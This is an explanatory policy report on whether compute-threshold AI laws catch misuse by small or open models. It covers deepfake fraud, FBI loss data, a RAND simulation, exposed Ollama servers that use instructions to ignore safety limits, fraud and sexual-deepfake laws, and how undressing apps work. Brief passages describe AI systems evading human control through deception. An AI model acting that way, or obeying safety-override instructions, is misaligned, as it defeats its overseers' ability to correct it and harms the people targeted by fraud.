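# Misuse incidents from small or open AI models and the limits of compute-threshold triggers

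## How training-compute triggers work and which risks they are meant to catch

A compute trigger is a rule that applies duties to an AI model or its developer once the model's training compute passes a set number. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. It is a rough measure of the size of a training effort, and governments have used it since 2023 to decide which models need special rules. The first compute trigger was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set reporting duties for companies whose models took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. By then the European Union had adopted a threshold of 10^25, and California,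 New York and Illinois have since enacted thresholds of 10^26.

The officials and researchers behind these triggers worried mainly about the most capable models, which might evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon or run a serious cyberattack. Much of the harm people have done with AI doesn't require such capable models. A modest model on modest hardware can produce a convincing fake of an executive's voice or a fake sexual image of an acquaintance. The next AI scandal big enough to make legislators act may well involve a model that no compute trigger covers, and they may then question the purpose of the threshold.

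### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers train it on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer first runs the model forward to get a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (one multiplication, one addition). It then works backward to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again. Two plus four makes six, and so, for a language model:

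training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 30 billion parameters, a size that one well-equipped computer can run, and suppose its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations

That is about 1/37 of the American threshold of 10^26 and just over a quarter of 10^25. The developer would have to train the same model on about 550 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold.

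Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The formula counts only the active parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters, of which 30 billion are active for any one token, comes out at the same 2.7 × 10^24. A model's size on disk is therefore a poor guide to whether it crosses a legal threshold.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of a few years ago, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a thousand such chips would take about 14 weeks to train the 30-billion-parameter model, and longer in practice because real training runs don't reach a chip's rated speed. Heim and Koessler also estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million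 and 10^25 about $7 million at 2024 rental rates, which they call optimistic. On the same assumptions, the example model would cost under $2 million, excluding staff and failed experiments.

There is less agreement about which stages of training to count than about how to do the arithmetic. The formula covers pre-training, the long first run on a huge body of text. Developers then improve the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, and by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. California's law counts all of these stages, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and the EU's law has a similar recital. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance deals with pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about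 1 per cent more compute, and that re-measuring every fine-tuned copy of a popular model would be impractical. The 1 per cent figure dates from 2024, before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

They also concede that improvements after pre-training can improve performance as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. With such improvements, the model in the example would perform like one trained with between 1.4 × 10^25 and 5.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold, even though its actual count would have barely changed.

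### What crossing the line does

Crossing a compute trigger doesn't mean that anyone has found the model dangerous. It means the developer now owes somebody information, tests or precautions.

The EU's AI Act is the fullest example of a compute trigger. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can present evidence that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users, so a model below 10^25 can still face the stricter rules.

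California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires less. A developer above the compute threshold must publish a short transparency report for each model it releases, and a large developer above the threshold must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill set no standards for what these documents must contain. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risk.

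| Law or bill | Count | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Law since 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Law since September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Law since December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Signed 6 July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 | Bill in Congress |
| Draft bill attributed to Anthropic | 10^25 | Circulating in Congress |

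The three state laws match by design. New York's definitions largely mirror California's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Illinois adopted the same scope and added an outside audit, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The FRONTIER Act could become the first comprehensive federal framework for such models, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).

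These numbers are current, though several people are trying to change them. California's Department of Technology must give the legislature its first review of the definition of "frontier model" by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to put SB 53 into effect, lists which companies the policy should cover as a choice still to be made. In October 2026, the investor and former White House AI adviser David Sacks attacked the draft bill attributed to the AI company Anthropic for setting its threshold at 10^25 FLOPs (his post is reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Sacks thinks this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The leading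 models now use about 10^27 FLOPs of training compute, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Sacks has a point about the gap, whatever one makes of the conclusion. When Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The American threshold was set there to catch models that did not exist yet. It hasn't changed since, and the best models now exceed it by a factor of ten. The European threshold covered a handful of models in 2024. By May 2026 it covered more than 30, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance site reporting data from the research group Epoch AI. A fixed threshold becomes less selective each year as more models exceed it. It can also miss a growing number of capable models, because better training methods let a smaller run do what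 used to take a large one.

### Two more conditions beside the count

American laws seldom rely on the compute count alone. The first addition is a condition on the developer's size, measured by revenue or AI spending. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to the SB 53 bill to avoid over-burdening smaller startups. The final law sets the threshold at $500 million in annual gross revenue, including affiliates, and reserves its most demanding duties for developers above it. A developer that exceeds the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold still has lighter reporting duties. A federal draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, goes further by writing a revenue threshold into the definition of "frontier developer", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That would seem to exclude a small company with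 a very large model altogether.

The second addition is a minimum-harm test, which sets the number of deaths or the amount of damage a risk must involve before the law treats it as catastrophic. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Europe is stricter. *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists a death among the events that reach the EU's threshold for a critical incident.

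An incident can fall outside a law because of the model's training compute, the developer's size, or the amount of harm. If a criminal gang steals $25 million with a voice clone from a small open model, the model is below the compute threshold. If a startup with $50 million in revenue trains a model past 10^26 operations and somebody uses it to attack a hospital network, the startup was too small to be required to write a framework for managing such a risk. If a man uses the flagship product of one of the richest AI companies in the world to help plan a shooting that kills nine people, the model and the company both meet their thresholds, but nine deaths is far short of the harm threshold of fifty.

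*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 rogue-AI hack involving OpenAI, although OpenAI is the kind of company the legislature had in mind. The drafters did not expect the compute threshold to be enough forever. In the bill's findings, reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025) in the AGORA database of AI laws, they acknowledge that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk too, and that this may require further legislation.

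### Misuse, loss of control and published weights

These laws address two different risks, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes using an AI system. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or operator and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Executive Order 14110 covered both in one definition, which listed weapons and cyberattacks alongside the "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", and most later laws have kept them together.

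More training compute adds little to the harm from most misuse, because a person supplies the intention, the target and often a good part of the skill. The model only has to be good enough, and for some time models have been good enough to imitate a voice or make a fake nude from a photograph. Biological weapons are the main exception. Most people who might want one lack the expertise to make it, so a model that could supply that expertise would matter a great deal, and only a very capable model could do so.

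Loss of control depends on the AI system's own ability to get around its safeguards, hide what it is doing and keep going when people try to stop it. If these abilities grow with training compute, a compute threshold is a sensible way to decide which models to watch. How much they do is an empirical question on which researchers disagree. Compute triggers may fail to catch deepfake tools, but that is little evidence about how well they work for loss of control.

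Who holds the model matters as well. Users reach a hosted model only through its provider, which can monitor them, refuse them or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it and change it, and nobody can recall it. Most duties that follow from a compute trigger quietly assume hosting. A provider can report an incident because it can see what its users did. California's Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announced proposals in November 2026 for the state to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and that would work on a hosted model. Copies of an open one sit on strangers' computers. (The July 2025 committee amendments to SB 53 had already bumped into this. They asked developers to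 disclose whether they could shut down a model "under their control".)

Changing an open model also takes very little compute. IAPP's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* notes that a company fine-tuning somebody else's model is unlikely to use anywhere near 10^26 operations to do so. Someone who removes the safety training from an open-weight model with a few days of fine-tuning will in practice never reach a compute trigger.

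A model's openness is separate from its size. A developer can publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and many small models are available only through a provider's website. A compute trigger can apply to a large open model before release, but it can do almost nothing once the weights are public.

### Why regulators count before the harm

Fraud and the publication of sexual images without consent are ordinarily handled by conduct rules, laws that apply to an act whichever model the offender used. The harm to a fraud victim doesn't depend on how much compute was used to train the model. Heim and Koessler write that tort and criminal law "should of course not hinge on compute thresholds". *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, suggests that compute could still play a smaller part in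 these areas of law, because a court might treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm.

Conduct rules cover small models, open models and models nobody has thought of yet, which a compute trigger can't do. But they deter only people who fear punishment, and otherwise take effect after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for stolen money, but it is much worse for a pathogen. If a developer can no longer stop its system, a penalty won't restore control.

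A compute trigger can apply before a model exists. California's definition, as reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, covers a person who has trained "or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and counts computing power that person "intends to use". The EU's duty to notify likewise applies when a model has crossed the compute threshold or will cross it. This is possible because large training runs cost millions of dollars, so developers budget for them and know in advance how much compute they will use. A capability trigger, which applies duties once a model performs above a set level on tests of dangerous abilities, cannot apply until there is a model to test.

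That early warning is one of six reasons Heim and Koessler gave for using compute as a first filter, in the first full statement of the case. The most important, by their own account, is that compute tracks capability. Researchers have found scaling laws by which more training compute, with data and parameters to match, lowers a model's prediction error, and lower error tends to improve its ability at real tasks. Compute is also cheap to measure. It is hard to cheat on, since a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a worse model, whereas a developer can train a model to look harmless on a test. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets. And because compute rises with spending, a high threshold exempts universities and startups.

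Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk, because it predicts error rates, which predict abilities, which predict risk, each only imperfectly. The computer scientist Sara Hooker had made much the same criticism that year and drawn a harsher conclusion from it. Heim and Koessler answer that a crude measure is fine if crossing the threshold imposes little burden. In their scheme, compute is used to select a few models for notification and testing, and the test results then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. EU law already does something similar with online platforms, which take on extra duties at 45 million monthly users before anyone has shown that a given platform does harm.

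A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. The law-journal article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that pace, closing the 37-fold gap between the example model and 10^26 operations would take a little over five doublings, or roughly four years. A model trained with 2.7 × 10^24 operations would then match one that needed 10^26 under older methods, yet it would still fall below the legal threshold. Heim and Koessler expected this and wanted regulators to keep revising the threshold, up or down.

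The 2024 paper on regulatory design also says that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, that other rules should deal with those, and that in a full body of AI law most requirements should not depend on compute. So a fraud or an attack carried out with a small model doesn't refute the case for using compute as a filter. But legislators under pressure after a disaster usually start from what happened and whether existing law applied to it. If the model was small or open, or fewer than fifty people died, they might add a conduct rule and leave the compute trigger in place, lower or supplement the threshold, or drop it. Dropping it would also remove the one part of the law written to catch a system that escapes human control.

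## Deepfake payment fraud

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee put aside his doubts and joined a video call with what appeared to be the CFO and several other colleagues, but were AI-generated deepfakes of real people. He then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five bank accounts. Fortune (2024) reported that May that Arup was the victim.

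*Combating frauds involving deepfake*, the Hong Kong government's written answer to a legislator in June 2024, gives the police account of the method. Investigators believed that the fraudsters had downloaded public video and audio of the CFO and used them to fabricate a recording of a meeting. Nobody on the other side of the call was live, so the employee never interacted with the fake CFO. The fraudsters gave their instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. Faking a recording is easier than impersonating an executive in real time, because the fraudsters can take as long as they like to make it.

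The police named no software, and the case was still open when they gave this account. Arup told the South China Morning Post that none of its internal systems were compromised and that it couldn't go into detail during the investigation. The model has not been publicly identified and may have been a small open one or a commercial service, so legislators who wanted to regulate the kind of model used in the fraud wouldn't have known which kind to cover.

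Hong Kong's police had recorded two other deepfake frauds at the time. In one, a syndicate used a face-swapping program to apply for online loans in other people's names. The case involved about HK$200,000, and police arrested nine people. In the other, an employee of a trading company sent almost HK$4 million after nearly 30 minutes on video with a fake boss. The legislator's question had cited a study reporting a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in a year, but the police had recorded three cases since they began keeping separate statistics in 2023.

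The *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), a bill in Congress, cites two AI voice impersonations of American officials that year in its findings. According to the bill, hackers breached the personal phone of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in May and used AI to imitate her voice to senators, governors and business leaders. In July, somebody used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, in calls to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The apparent aim of the Rubio calls was to get information and access to accounts, rather than a payment as in the Arup case. The findings don't identify the model used in either case.

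### What the loss figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from victims of online crime, included a section on AI for the first time in its 25-year history. The bureau received 22,364 AI-linked complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. That is about 4 per cent of the more than $20.9 billion in losses from all online crime that AARP reported from the same data.

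Most of that 4 per cent has little to do with fake executives. Investment scams account for $632 million of it, out of $8.6 billion lost to such scams overall, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That leaves about $260 million for everything else. The Arup fraud would belong under what the FBI calls business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. The FBI puts those losses at $3 billion for 2025. Even if all of the $260 million belonged in that category, which it surely doesn't, AI would account for less than a tenth of the $3 billion.

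The bureau warned that its AI figures might be too low. One likely reason is that they come from complaints that mention AI, and victims who never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic have no reason to mention it. Some complaints probably err in the other direction, since victims of ordinary fraud may prefer to blame AI. The $893 million is best read as the amount that victims connected with AI.

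Losses from business email compromise rose only slightly, from $2.9 billion in 2023 to about $3 billion in 2025, although convincing voice clones became much cheaper and easier to make over that period. AI may have changed how criminals commit this fraud more than how much they steal.

None of these incidents comes near the harm that frontier AI laws describe. The combined losses from all 22,364 complaints over the year are less than the $1 billion that California's SB 53 requires from a single incident.

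### The RAND simulation

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the American policy research organisation RAND, tried to work out how much computing power crimes of this kind need. The paper is the most direct criticism of compute thresholds on misuse grounds. It concentrates on low-compute models, meaning those with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

The first part of the paper covers how fast small models are improving. Puri downloaded results for more than 5,000 open language models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The leaderboard scores each model on six tests, in areas such as following instructions, mathematics and graduate-level science, and Puri averaged these into one score out of 100. For each score and date, Puri then took the models that had beaten that score and recorded the size a quarter of the way up from the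 smallest. For a score of 35, that size fell about tenfold in a year. The pattern was similar for scores from 30 to 50, and the best model on the leaderboard scored 52.

Hosted models got cheaper as well. OpenAI charged $120 per million tokens of output for one version of GPT-4 in early 2023, and later sold GPT-4.1, which performed comparably on many tests, for about a fifteenth of that price.

Puri also collected experiments on whether people can tell fakes from real media. People spotted fake faces from StyleGAN2, an image model with under a billion parameters, about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did about as well with synthetic speech from a set of lightweight audio models, one of which has fewer than 10 million parameters, roughly 3,000 times smaller than the paper's ceiling for a small model.

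The central part is a simulation of four campaigns, each scaled to a real event:

| Campaign | Real event that set the scale | Load in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails | Ubiquiti, a US network company, lost over $46 million in 2015 | Up to 25,000 messages in 15 to 30 days |
| Voice-clone calls | Phone scams in a 2023 survey by the security firm McAfee | A spoken reply within 1 to 2 seconds |
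| Fake nude images | The DeepNude app of 2019 | About 100,000 images over weeks or months |
| Social media bots | Automated accounts around the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |

For each campaign, Puri calculated how fast a chip would have to work by adding up the operations needed to generate all the text, images and audio, then dividing by the time available. The operation counts came from measurements on a V100, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip. Because message lengths and the criminal's choice of model are uncertain, the study repeated the calculation many times with different values and took the middle 95 per cent of the results. It then multiplied the upper end by ten, to allow for work the simulation had left out, and divided the lower end by ten.

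A single V100, or Apple's desktop chip, the M2 Ultra, could cover much of each range. Ten V100s would exceed the upper estimate for all four campaigns. Puri notes that that many V100s would cost "mere thousands of dollars" second-hand and that neither chip was under American export controls.

A rough check bears this out. Take the largest version of the bot campaign, with 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each from a 30-billion-parameter model. Running a model costs about two operations per parameter for each token, as in the forward half of the training formula:

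2 × (3 × 10^10) × (10^5 × 100) = 6 × 10^17 operations

One A100, the chip in Heim and Koessler's example, would do that computation in about half an hour at its rated speed. Reading the prompts would add some computation, but far too little to change the conclusion.

### Running a model is not training it

Compute triggers are based on the operations used to train a model, while the 6 × 10^17 operations above are for using one. Training the 30-billion-parameter model from the previous section takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations, about 4.5 million times as many. A criminal with ten A100s, which are faster than V100s, would need about 27 years to do that training, but can skip it because a company has already paid for it and published the model.

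So the finding about ten old chips bears more directly on export controls, which restrict who can buy chips and which Puri also criticises. It doesn't show that a training threshold is in the wrong place. For compute triggers, the size of the models matters. Puri says all the models in the study fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the formula makes that easy to believe.

The tenfold fall is in parameters, but training compute depends on parameters multiplied by training tokens. A model ten times smaller, trained on ten times as much text, takes the same compute to train. Small models have improved partly because developers train them for longer, so the compute needed for a given ability has probably fallen more slowly than model size. Estimates put the gain from better algorithms at a doubling about every nine months, or roughly two and a half times a year.

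The data are also old. The preprint is dated 30 January 2026, but its web sources have access dates of May 2025, and "the past year" in the study seems to mean the year before that. Small models have improved considerably since, so the paper probably understates its case on this point. The study can't show whether the rate has stayed at tenfold. Puri also concedes that developers may have tuned models to do well on such tests, which would make high scores weaker evidence of ability.

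A harder problem for the argument is that the simulation measures what it takes to produce the material, not whether the material works. Puri says it is "not totally proven" that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out these campaigns. The evidence for the voice-scam case is also thin. The study labels it as affecting about 25 per cent of Americans, but a quarter of the adults McAfee surveyed had experienced such a scam *or knew someone who had*. None of the four cases involves video, so the simulation doesn't cover what happened to Arup, though a recorded call doesn't require generating anything in real time.

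Payment frauds could be this large before criminals had generative AI to write their emails. Ubiquiti lost over $46 million in 2015, nearly twice Arup's loss. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) graded earlier studies on whether they had shown that open models add risk beyond what criminals could already do and what defences already stopped. It credited a 2023 paper on disinformation with showing that models make content cheaper, but marked it down for not examining whether there was demand for the content or whether it had any effect. The same criticism applies to the RAND simulation, which is good evidence that a lack of compute won't stop a fraudster but weak evidence of how much more fraud there will be.

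### Could the limit simply come down?

Puri rejects lowering the limits until they catch these campaigns, because ordinary work uses as much compute or more. Of the five legitimate jobs the study examined, training a recommendation system of the kind that picks online adverts took 10^18 to 10^19 operations, and predicting the structures of 559 proteins with Google DeepMind's AlphaFold took 10^17 to 10^18. A criminal could use the compute of the academic protein experiment to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. This is less than it sounds, because the study counts single tokens and spoken words as pieces.

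Puri's claim that all five jobs need more compute than every campaign is too strong. In the paper's table, a day of transcription in a 20-seat call centre takes 10^13 to 10^14 operations, and a day of filtering email for a 1,000-person organisation takes 10^14 to 10^15. The smallest version of the bot campaign, with 50,000 short posts from a 2-billion-parameter model, needs about 10^16, which is more than either. The paper also undercounts the email tokens, giving 800,000 when 1,000 employees with 100 emails each and 100 tokens per email makes 10 million. With the correct number, the filter needs roughly as much compute as the smallest bot campaign.

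The policy conclusion still holds because it requires only that fraud and legitimate research use overlapping amounts of compute, and they clearly do. Any limit on the compute used to run models that stopped the fraudster would also stop the protein lab.

Lowering the training threshold would run into a similar problem. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 operations, so the American threshold would have to fall by a factor of about 160 to cover it. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that run would cost under half a million dollars. The law would then cover many universities and startups but still miss the tiny audio models.

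Puri would prefer governments to test what models can do, regardless of size, and help institutions withstand attacks. Puri acknowledges that tests go out of date, developers can train models to fail them, and both measures need funding. The useful defences against payment fraud are mostly ordinary. Hong Kong's police suggest calling the person back and asking whoever is on screen to turn their head, which a recording can't do on request.

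### Open models on other people's computers

A fraudster may not even need ten old chips if they can use a model running on someone else's computer. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security company SentinelOne) and the internet-scanning company Censys, looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for using open models on one's own machine. Normally only the owner can reach the model, but some owners have changed a setting, knowingly or not, that opens it to the whole internet. Over 293 days the researchers found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries. Many appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

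The models were small, most commonly 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the most popular families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. Nearly half of the machines offered tool-calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. On at least 201 machines, about one in 870, the researchers saw standard instructions that tell the model to ignore its safety limits, though they could count only machines whose instructions were visible.

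Anyone who finds one of these machines can send it work while the owner pays for the electricity, and there is no provider to notice fraud or close an account. SentinelLABS adds that many of the machines use home internet connections, so the authorities may struggle to find out whom to contact.

Not all accounts of the study are accurate, however. Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* correctly reported that criminals could commandeer these machines for spam, phishing or disinformation. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-written summary, claims that hackers are already exploiting thousands of models for scams and child sexual abuse material. The researchers scanned for exposed machines but did not observe anyone using them to commit crimes, so the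 study does not give legislators proof of a crime wave.

### The fraud bills in Congress

Members of Congress have responded to AI fraud mainly with conduct rules. Three bills deal with it directly:

| Bill | Introduced | What it would penalise | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act (H.R. 6306) | November 2025 | Mail, wire and bank fraud, money laundering and impersonating federal officials, when AI assisted the crime | Fines of up to $1 million in most cases; up to $2 million and 30 years in prison for bank fraud |
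| Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act (S. 3495) | December 2025 | Copying a person's image or voice to defraud; AI calls and texts that don't disclose the AI | Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act (S. 3982) | March 2026 | Posing as a real or invented person through a realistic digital imitation, to defraud | Up to 3 years in prison, forfeiture, FTC enforcement |

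None of them mentions training compute. The Deterrence Act borrows its definition of AI from a 2020 statute, and that definition is broad enough to cover phone apps as well as frontier models. Federal law already allows up to 20 years in prison for wire fraud and 30 for bank fraud, so the bill mostly adds larger fines, which may not deter a gang that has just taken $25 million. A prosecutor would also have to prove that AI assisted the crime, which could be difficult when nobody has recovered the software.

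The *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* avoids that difficulty. Its definition covers imitations made with AI "or any other computer-generated or technological means", so the offence depends on the deception, and the type of software hardly matters. The act would also apply to offenders abroad and have the FTC list the ten countries where most of these frauds originate. Senator Blunt Rochester's office lists Microsoft and the Center for AI Safety among its supporters. The center is best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, and it evidently sees no conflict between that concern and supporting a fraud law that ignores model size.

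The *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act* (2025) comes closest to covering the companies that make the tools. The Act would prohibit giving "substantial assistance" to someone when the helper knows, or should reasonably know, that the person is committing this kind of fraud. That might apply to a voice-cloning service that ignores obvious signs of crime among its customers, but it would rarely apply to a developer who published an open model and doesn't know who is using it.

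The 2025 Deterrence Act raises the same penalties for financial crimes as a November 2024 version that died with the last Congress. The 2025 version, which followed the Wiles and Rubio calls, adds findings and a section on impersonating officials. The incidents led the sponsors to cover another kind of conduct, but there is no sign that they led anyone to consider compute thresholds. Even the Great American AI Act draft, which has fraud penalties alongside its rules for frontier developers, addresses fraud by penalizing conduct.

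The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on 3 August, listed all three bills as "Introduced". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, as of mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

Bills about scams in general have advanced further. In September the House passed the GUARD Act, which would let local police spend existing federal grants on fraud investigations (Reddick, 2026, *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools*). In November it passed a bill against scam centres with links to China (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *House Passes Select Committee-Supported Legislation Cracking Down on China-Linked Scam Centers*). The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, the only AI law that Steptoe listed as enacted,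 concerns sexual images.

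## Sexual deepfakes and the laws that followed

Sexual deepfakes are the only misuse of AI in the United States that has led to a federal statute, so they are the closest thing to a test of how legislators respond to an AI scandal.

In October 2023 a boy at a high school in Aledo, Texas, copied photographs of 14-year-old Elliston Berry and several of her friends from social media. He used an AI app to make them appear naked and shared the images on Snapchat. That same month, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that classmates had done much the same to them, and one of the girls, Francesca Mani, began lobbying politicians. Berry's family spent almost nine months trying to get Snapchat to remove the pictures. The company removed them after the office of Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, contacted it.

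In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X, where a single post got more than 45 million views before the platform took it down. The news site 404 Media traced some of the images to people using Designer, an image generator hosted by Microsoft. The events that prompted Congress to act therefore involved both a cheap app and a product of one of the world's largest companies.

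Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. Berry and Mani campaigned for it, and Melania Trump took it up as first lady. Meta and Snap, which would have to comply with it, also supported it. The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote and the House by 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The bill probably passed more easily because it does not regulate model training.

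### What the Act forbids

The first part of the Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, or to threaten to do so. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. For images of adults, prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it.

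The Act covers a fake if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real picture. Its definition, like the one in the AI Fraud Accountability Act, isn't limited to AI, so it covers a careful Photoshop job as well as the output of a model of any size. But a person who makes a fake and keeps it private commits no offence under the Act, and neither does the company that supplied the app.

The second part requires websites and apps that host user content to give people a way to report intimate images. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a platform that receives a valid request must remove the image and its duplicates within 48 hours or face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. The FTC enforces this part. Civil liberties groups opposed it because a company facing a two-day deadline will tend to delete images before checking the reports, which invites false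 reports against lawful pictures.

### Enforcement since May 2026

The criminal offence took effect at once, but platforms had a year to prepare, until 19 May 2026. The FTC wrote to the large platforms on 11 May to remind them of the deadline, according to the National Law Review. Just after the deadline, it sent warnings to 12 companies that run "nudify" sites, where a customer uploads a photograph of a clothed person and gets back a fake nude.

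The FTC faulted these companies for having no process through which victims could ask for images to be removed, not for making the images, which the Act doesn't prohibit. The removal duty covers platforms that host what users post, so it may not apply to a site that delivers an image to one customer and never displays it. The FTC added that the letter did "not reflect a formal determination" of a violation.

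In September the FTC was asking victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It doesn't appear to have sued any platform under the Act so far.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a quarterly list from the AI Incident Database, includes two men charged under the Act, one of whom allegedly published hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography. In June the Justice Department seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) described a "flurry of prosecutions" by July and reported doubts about some of the cases.

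In September, a court handed down the first sentence under the Act, giving James Strahler 15 years for crimes that involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). That is far above the Act's maximum for any single image, so the sentence must rest on other charges or many counts. State prosecutors could also act without waiting for Congress. The same month, New York's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 sites that showed 1,200 people's likenesses (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*).

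It is hard to tell whether any of this has reduced the harm. Atherton's list includes school cases from Texas, Illinois and Tasmania dated between February and April 2026, at least nine months after the American offence was created. Atherton warns against reading such lists as a measure of frequency, because they partly reflect what the editor chose to research.

### How an undressing app works

The first notorious app of this kind, DeepNude, appeared in June 2019, four years before any compute trigger existed. Its developer had trained a small image-to-image network on about 10,000 photographs of naked women, and the app worked only on women. The developer withdrew it within days of press coverage, but copies kept circulating.

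Most later tools use diffusion models. A developer trains a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and teaching the network to remove it. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture that fits a text description. For undressing, the software marks the clothed area of a photograph and has the model fill in only that area, guided by the surrounding face, pose, skin tone and lighting. The resulting image combines the person's real face with a body the model generated.

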